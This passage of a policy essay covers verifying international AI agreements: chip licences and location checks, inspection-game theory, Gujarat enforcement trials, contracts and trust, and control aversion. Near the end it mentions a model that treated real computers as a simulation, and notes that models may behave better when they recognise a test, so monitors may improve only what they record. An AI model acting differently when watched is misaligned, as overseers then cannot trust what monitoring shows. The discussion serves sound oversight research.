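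But whoever issues the licences could also withhold them from a country that had done nothing wrong. Pentagon officials objected to the idea that an American supplier might switch off Claude during a war. A government would have far more reason to object if a rival could disable its hospitals' software, its banks and its military planning all at once. The issuer would be most tempted to misuse this power in a crisis, when each side most needs to trust the other. Even if no government misused it, a hacker might, or the licence servers might fail.

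Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This makes abuse by one country harder, but it also lets a violator's ally protect it, much as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. In another design, the host country issues licences to its own chips, and the inspecting country can see each licence but can't block it. The inspecting country would learn of secret clusters but would have to respond to a breach by other means, and the host country would depend less on its rival's restraint.

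A state should know exactly what a device can do before allowing it into its data centres. A sensor clipped around a cable can't stop a chip, but a processor between the chip and the network might be able to, even if the treaty says it never will, because a software update could change what it does.

### Location checks for export control

The United States is already debating a simpler check. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have got around the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the rate used above, that many chips working together would perform 10^25 operations in about 16 hours. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, but an agreement that covered only declared chips could miss computing power on this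 scale. Owners might also hesitate to declare smuggled chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies that export the most advanced chips to build in a way to verify where the chips are, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method, which uses a timed signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

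Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a late reply doesn't prove smuggling. A smuggler can't make a distant chip reply faster, but Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

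*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a central system of such signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. It found that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost that is feasible but not trivial. But it found significant shortcomings that CSET thinks the debate has neglected. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

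Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill in Congress, replies that the bill must not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning. The bill therefore separates monitoring chips from disabling them, as does the licence design that only lets the inspecting country observe. A foreign buyer may still doubt that this separation will last, since a later law could expand what the chip reports or does.

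Verifying location is also only a small part of what a treaty would need. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A chip in Singapore can respond to every location check on time while a customer in another country rents it to train a model the treaty forbids.

Export controls and treaties also differ in who agrees to the checks. The United States can make location checks a condition of sale without China's agreement, and the checks then apply to American chips in foreign hands. A treaty would have to cover chips in American data centres and chips that China makes for itself, and China would presumably want to monitor the American chips as closely as the United States monitored the Chinese ones. The technology could be useful for both purposes, but if Washington first uses it to keep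 chips away from China, Beijing may find it harder to accept as a neutral instrument later.

### An agreement before the tools are ready

Estimates of when the tools will be ready depend on how hard governments try. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods needed years of research, though engineers might design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. On December 1, 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. David is not an expert and used AI heavily for the research, but the prototypes described above support that judgement.

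If governments agreed to pause training before better verification tools existed, David (in Somerville) expects they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to verify that a data centre is switched off than that it is running only permitted work, because any large use of power is suspicious. But shutting data centres down is extremely expensive, since the same chips run the AI services that people and businesses use every day. Better tools would let data centres run permitted work during a pause, making it cheaper and easier to accept.

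Scher and Thiergart describe a possible middle course, which is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The link would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the data exchange that a large training run needs. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. A rival could not use the slow link to turn the chips off from abroad, as it could with a licence.

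Some people think inspectors could do the job with today's technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine equipment and digital records. In this view, only political will is missing. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately.

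But governments may lack that will because inspectors with so much access would learn a laboratory's secrets. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects talks between the United States and China to be vulnerable to concerns about access and verification. It notes that after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced the planned AI talks as a formal result, while the United States had not issued a parallel statement.

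The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, rejects countries' own reports as a replacement for external checks. Those reports would still be a useful starting point, because inspectors and intelligence agencies could check them against what they saw, and because a false declaration is better evidence of bad faith than no declaration.

An early agreement would also need to give each side a reason to stay in it. Peter Salib argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he therefore wants the United States to be prepared to encourage a mutual deal with a threat of "throttling", which it would give up in return for an agreed pace of AI development. Once a deal was in place, each side would also need a penalty for cheating. If detection is unreliable, the deterrence condition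 calls for a heavy penalty, such as broad trade sanctions. But sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so the other side might doubt that it would impose them over an ambiguous sensor reading.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both large training runs and dangerous AI research. Inspectors could check the limit on training by counting chips and monitoring data centres. Research would be harder to check, because a few people with a modest number of chips can discover a more efficient way to train a model. Inspectors would have little to count, so the rest of the world would mostly have to rely on those people or their colleagues to report the discovery.

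## Whether monitoring replaces promises or supports them

Inspectors can count chips but cannot observe ideas, so an agreement that limited AI research would have to rely on promises for whatever could not be monitored. This reasoning treats promises and monitoring as substitutes. Economists call two things substitutes when having more of one lowers the value of adding to the other, as with a car and a train pass, and complements when it raises that value, as with a camera and a good lens. If promises and monitoring are substitutes, a relying party can choose whichever takes fewer resources, but if they are complements, it may waste resources by securing only one.

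The deterrence condition gives some support to both views. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, each extra 10 percentage points of detection reduces the counterparty's expected return from a breach by 5. With a penalty of 90, the same increase reduces it by 10, so a heavier penalty makes additional monitoring more effective. But the heavier penalty also lowers the detection rate that the relying party needs from 20 to 10 percent, and monitoring beyond that rate adds nothing to deterrence. Penalties and monitoring are therefore complements until the expected return from a breach falls to zero, but substitutes for a relying party deciding how to reach that point.

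That calculation takes the detection rate as given. In practice, the rate depends on whether an inspector chooses to inspect, and an inspector who expects to find nothing would rather not.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model this as a contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may be tempted to break the rules. In a simple version with the same gain and penalty, the counterparty gets nothing extra for keeping its promise, gains 10 from a breach if nobody inspects, and loses 40 if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses 1 for each inspection and 20 for each undetected breach. An inspection always catches a breach in time to prevent the loss of 20. Each cell below gives the inspector's result first.

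| | Counterparty complies | Counterparty breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −1, 0 | −1, −40 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |

If the inspector always checked, the counterparty would always comply, and the checks would waste money. If the inspector therefore stopped checking, the counterparty would start to breach. In equilibrium, the inspector chooses at random whether to check and the counterparty chooses at random whether to comply, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

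If the inspector checks with probability *q*, the counterparty gains 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* on average from a breach, which is zero when *q* is 0.20. If the counterparty breaches with probability *b*, the inspector loses 20*b* on average by staying away and 1 by checking, and these are equal when *b* is 0.05. So the inspector checks 20 percent of the time and the counterparty breaches 5 percent of the time.

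The breach rate depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the inspector needs to check only 10 percent of the time, and the counterparty still breaches 5 percent of the time. The heavier penalty makes the counterparty more cautious at first, but the inspector can then check less often, which cancels the effect.

| Change to the original game | Inspector checks | Counterparty breaches |
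|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Penalty rises from 40 to 90 | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of an inspection falls from 1 to 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| An inspection catches only half of breaches | 40% | 10% |
| Inspector commits to a rate of 21% | 21% | 0% |

In the last row, the inspector announces a 21 percent inspection rate and keeps to it. The counterparty would then lose 0.5 on average by breaching, so it complies, and the inspector loses only 0.21 per period, all from inspections. Without the commitment, the inspector loses 1 on average, with 0.2 from inspections and 0.8 from the breaches it misses. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this as leadership, in which the inspector gains by announcing a strategy and being bound by it.

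A heavier penalty also helps a committed inspector. With a penalty of 90, it could commit to checking 11 percent of the time and lose only 0.11. The uncommitted inspector still loses 1, because what it gains by inspecting less is offset by missing more of the breaches.

However, the inspector will be tempted to break its own promise to inspect. Once the counterparty always complies, the inspector finds nothing and could save the 0.21 by quietly skipping inspections. A counterparty that suspects this will start to breach again. Monitoring therefore needs a commitment to inspect. A law could fix the number of inspections, a legislature could pay for them in advance, or both sides could watch a random draw that selects the sites. California's SB 53 does none of this, since it does not require the Attorney General to check any particular share of companies.

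Announcing an inspection procedure in advance can still secure compliance when inspections sometimes raise false alarms. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections over time in which the inspector tells the inspected party its procedures beforehand. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then complies with the agreed rules, and the remaining problem is to choose a good procedure.

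In a talk summarised by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, Bernhard von Stengel described an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over many periods. The inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy, but only "as long as inspections remain". A treaty with a yearly quota of inspections would therefore be weakest after the year's last visit, unless the inspected state didn't know it was the last.

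### When an inspector would rather not commit

The advantage of commitment depends on what the inspector wants. The inspector in the game above wants to avoid breaches, but one who earns a bonus of 20 for each catch and doesn't suffer from missed breaches has no reason to deter them. On average, that inspector would break even without a commitment and lose 0.21 with one. A regulator that pays inspectors only for the violations they find may end up with inspectors whose income depends on violations.

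Commitment can also be a mistake when the authorities can repair the harm afterwards. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* compares an enforcer that fixes its strategy first with one that waits to see how much non-compliance occurs and then adjusts its effort. Waiting is sometimes better. For example, a bank that can reverse fraudulent payments may do well to concentrate on the accounts where fraud has appeared. A government worried about a stolen AI model can't undo the theft, so it has much less to gain by waiting.

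The game fits AI companies fairly well when a regulator visits often and can impose fines, because a company can weigh the odds of being caught and change its behaviour. For a vendor watching its own customers, catching a breach may not be worth the 20 the game assumes, because the vendor could lose a large contract if it acts. If that loss exceeds the benefit of stopping the misuse, the vendor has a reason not to look.

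States can have the same problem. If a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would do the accuser 25 units of harm, through revealed intelligence and diplomatic trouble, and catching a violation would bring 20 units of benefit, the accuser would never request one. In the simple game, the other side would then breach every time. No member has requested a challenge inspection since 1997, as the game predicts, but most members appear to have complied anyway, probably because they had little use for chemical weapons.

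Checking an AI system can take so little effort that a developer never has to choose when to inspect. Software can examine every action, and it keeps doing so after a year of finding nothing. The temptation to relax returns when people have to read the alerts, or when a team wants to switch off a monitor that slows its work. A model may also not respond to a published checking rate, for instance if it misunderstands its situation, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it treated real computers as a simulation.

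### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

In the game, an inspector who doubled its checks from 20 to 40 percent and kept to the new rate would end breaches. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where the researchers also ran their experiment on auditors. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers required it to assign the extra visits at random.

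Plants assigned extra inspections complied only slightly more often. More visits gave the regulator more chances to see violations, but, as J-PAL explains, smaller violations tend to escape enforcement. For a plant moderately over the limit, the regulator had increased *p* while *L* stayed close to zero, so even doubling *p* would leave the expected penalty trivial.

Duflo and colleagues emphasise a related explanation, that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. They used the experiment to model how the regulator selects plants and found that it concentrates inspections on those it expects to be dirtiest. These may get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants get less than one. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

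This complicates the advice to commit to a checking rate. The researchers in effect bound the regulator to make extra visits, but they also stopped it from using what it knew to choose where those visits went. An inspector can commit to a total number of visits and still choose most of the sites, and the Gujarat results support letting it do so. The regulator chose sites well, even though Duflo and colleagues found that its information on pollution was poor. They conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so the small effect of the extra visits is not an argument against monitoring in general.

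The factor of three comes from a simulation, and it applies to a regulator that knew its plants from years of visits. An AI regulator would gain less from choosing which companies to inspect, because it has few past violations to learn from and few enough large developers that it could inspect them all. It would still have to choose which models, teams and records to examine within each company, and a tip from an employee could be as useful for that as many random checks.

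A counterparty that learns what attracts inspectors can avoid it. A developer planning to evade a limit on training would keep its computing records looking ordinary, and an operator of a hidden data centre would avoid buying conspicuous amounts of power. Some random checks are therefore worth keeping, even if most find nothing. Between rival states, random checks are also hard for the inspected side to call harassment, whereas an inspector allowed to choose sites on suspicion can claim to suspect a breach at any site it wants to spy on.

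### The same monitors under different rules

A later trial in Gujarat gave plants devices that measured their smoke continuously. According to early results reported by EPIC India, a research centre that worked on the trial, the regulator sent more letters and warnings, and pollution fell across the whole sample, but plants with the devices did not emit less than plants without them. Those still waiting for a device may have cut their emissions early because they expected to be monitored soon. Better data may also not have been enough to reduce emissions.

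The regulator then used the devices to set up a market in the city of Surat. Plants in the market had to hold permits for the particulates they emitted, and could trade those permits with one another. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2023) compared 162 plants randomly assigned to the market with others that stayed under the old rules. All 317 plants had continuous monitors. The plants in the market cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent compared with the others, and held enough permits 99 percent of the time.

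Both groups had the monitors, so the difference must come from the rules attached to the readings. Under the old rules, a plant had little to fear unless its violation was severe. In the market, every additional kilogram of smoke used up a permit the plant could have sold, so even a small change in the readings cost or earned it money. The trial can't separate this effect from the other advantage of a market, which is that plants that can cut pollution cheaply do more of the cutting. But it is good evidence that monitoring and a binding obligation can be complements, because the same devices led to much lower emissions once the readings had consequences.

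An AI regulator could copy the idea of small, automatic consequences without creating a market. A developer that missed a promised safety test might lose permission to expand its use of a model until it completed the test. Between states, the temporary pause of a data centre that Baker and colleagues suggest would be another such consequence. A fine that depends on a prosecutor winning a lawsuit is more like Gujarat's old system.

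Monitors inside AI companies already work in roughly this way when they block a forbidden action as well as record it, because the block follows automatically from the detection.

### Contracts and trust between firms

Business researchers ask a similar question about companies that buy from each other. A company can write a detailed contract or rely on relational governance, which means trust, shared information and the expectation of working together again. A common view is that these are substitutes, because partners who trust each other don't need a long contract and having one may suggest distrust.

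Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, tested this view on survey data about companies that bought information services. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to use more relational governance, and vice versa. Poppo and Zenger found that combining the two improved how well the exchanges performed. They argue that a contract makes expectations and procedures clear but cannot cover everything, so the partners need trust and cooperation for the rest.

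Companies that do repeated business don't necessarily give up written terms either. *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, a study of technology development deals between companies, notes a growing body of theory and evidence against the intuition that companies expecting to deal with each other again will replace formal terms with informal ones whenever they can. Other studies have reached almost every possible answer, including that trust and contracts are substitutes in some relationships and complements in others.

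Surveys like Poppo and Zenger's are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trials because nobody assigned contracts at random. When a deal is important, a company may put more effort into both the contract and the relationship, and the deal may go better because managers pay attention to it. Trust also differs from monitoring. What these researchers call relational governance includes sharing information, which helps a relying party see what its partner does, but it also includes a willingness to go without checking.

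The results are most relevant to AI companies and their commercial customers, who can enforce their contracts in court and often expect to renew them. Even then, a contract can help or obstruct monitoring, depending on its wording. A clause that gives the supplier a right to audit makes breaches easier to find, but one that forbids it to open the customer's files, like the one that hampered Microsoft's investigation of Unit 8200, makes them harder to find.

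A military customer differs from a commercial one because the government can blacklist a supplier as well as decline to renew. Anthropic and the Department of War had worked together for two years without a recorded breach, but this history did not protect the relationship once they disagreed about the terms. States can build working relationships through regular talks and shared alerts, but no court will fill the gaps in their agreements. The comparison with commercial relationships mostly fails for AI systems. A company can work with the same supplier for a decade, but a developer may replace a model within months, and good experience with the old model is only partial evidence about the new one.

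### When control reduces goodwill

A relying party can also lose by imposing control, because people who would have behaved well voluntarily may stop doing so. The best-known demonstration is a laboratory experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, published in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One participant, the principal, first chose whether to set a minimum number of points that another, the agent, had to give. The agent then decided how many points to give, and the principal received two for each one given. *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) reports that in one version with 72 agents, the agents gave an average of 23 points when left free and 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. The principal therefore received an average of 46 points from a free agent and 35 from a controlled one.

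The minimum stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but enough of the others responded by giving less that the principal did worse overall. This loss was clear only when the minimum was low. With a higher minimum, the principal gained more from the selfish agents, and the remaining disadvantage was too small to be statistically significant.

Later experiments supported only part of this. Kessler and Leider describe three attempts to repeat the result:

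- Hagemann found almost the same difference, 5.3 points against the original 5.5, but had only 30 agents in each group, too few to rule out chance. Free agents also gave more when the instructions said the principal could "force" a transfer, which led Hagemann to suspect that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted.
- Schnedler and Vadovic found that some agents gave less when controlled, but the average was slightly higher with control.
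- Ploner and colleagues ran three experiments with real money and found that control left the principal worse off in only one of them, and there only when the minimum was relatively low.

FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a public database of replications, likewise records a mixed outcome for a 2012 paper that reports four repetitions, although its researchers say they "largely confirm" that hidden costs exist. The two assessments disagree less than they seem to, because most of these experiments found that some agents became less generous when controlled, but usually too few to outweigh the benefit of the minimum.

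Kessler and Leider then tried to find out when control does do more harm than good. Their agents started with 120 units, worth five cents each, and the principal again received double whatever the agent gave. Before learning their roles, the two players could agree that the agent would give 40, which would leave both with 80. Nothing enforced this agreement. A separate restriction, if imposed, required the agent to give at least 4. The researchers varied whether one player could impose the restriction or both had to choose it, and whether they decided before or after learning their roles.

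Control harmed the principal only when four conditions were all met: the players had a norm of generous giving, such as an agreement to give 40; one player imposed the restriction on the other without being subject to it; the restriction was weak; and the agent was someone who did not use control when playing the principal. If there was no such norm, or if both players had agreed to the restriction, the principal did better with control.

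These results imply that a player who has promised to give 40 and then faces a compulsory minimum of 4 gets almost no additional pressure to keep the promise, but learns that the other player expects the worst. A restriction that both sides accept doesn't convey that expectation. A relying party that already has a promise should therefore either get the counterparty's consent to a check or make the check strong enough to change the counterparty's behavior.

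Who imposes the control seems to matter as well. De Chiara's *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* reports a stronger negative reaction to control by a direct superior than by a more distant one. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* finds that the costs are smaller when control takes the form of impersonal rules. This is mildly encouraging for laws and treaties, which apply the same rules to everyone. A country that accepts inspectors under a treaty and sends its own to the other side is in a very different position from an agent whose principal has singled it out.

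Coe and Vaynman argue that the main objection to treaty inspections is that they could expose military secrets. Agreeing to inspections doesn't make those secrets safer. Officials can still resent being watched, but these experiments involved individuals playing for a few dollars, and governments usually have larger concerns.

AI companies' situation may be closer to the experiments because much of their safety work goes beyond what the law requires. A law that demands very little could lead some of them to treat the minimum as sufficient. This need not happen, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and kept publishing Risk Reports that its voluntary policy called for. Evaluators who depend on a company's staff to point out problems would still be wise to agree on their methods with those staff, because people who feel accused may answer questions less fully.

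Experiments on students cannot show whether monitoring makes an AI system behave worse. A model trained on human writing might imitate human resentment of monitoring, and a developer could test for this by giving it the same tasks with and without a notice that it is being monitored. There is better evidence for the opposite problem, that models may behave better when they recognise a test. An obvious monitor may therefore improve only the behaviour it records.
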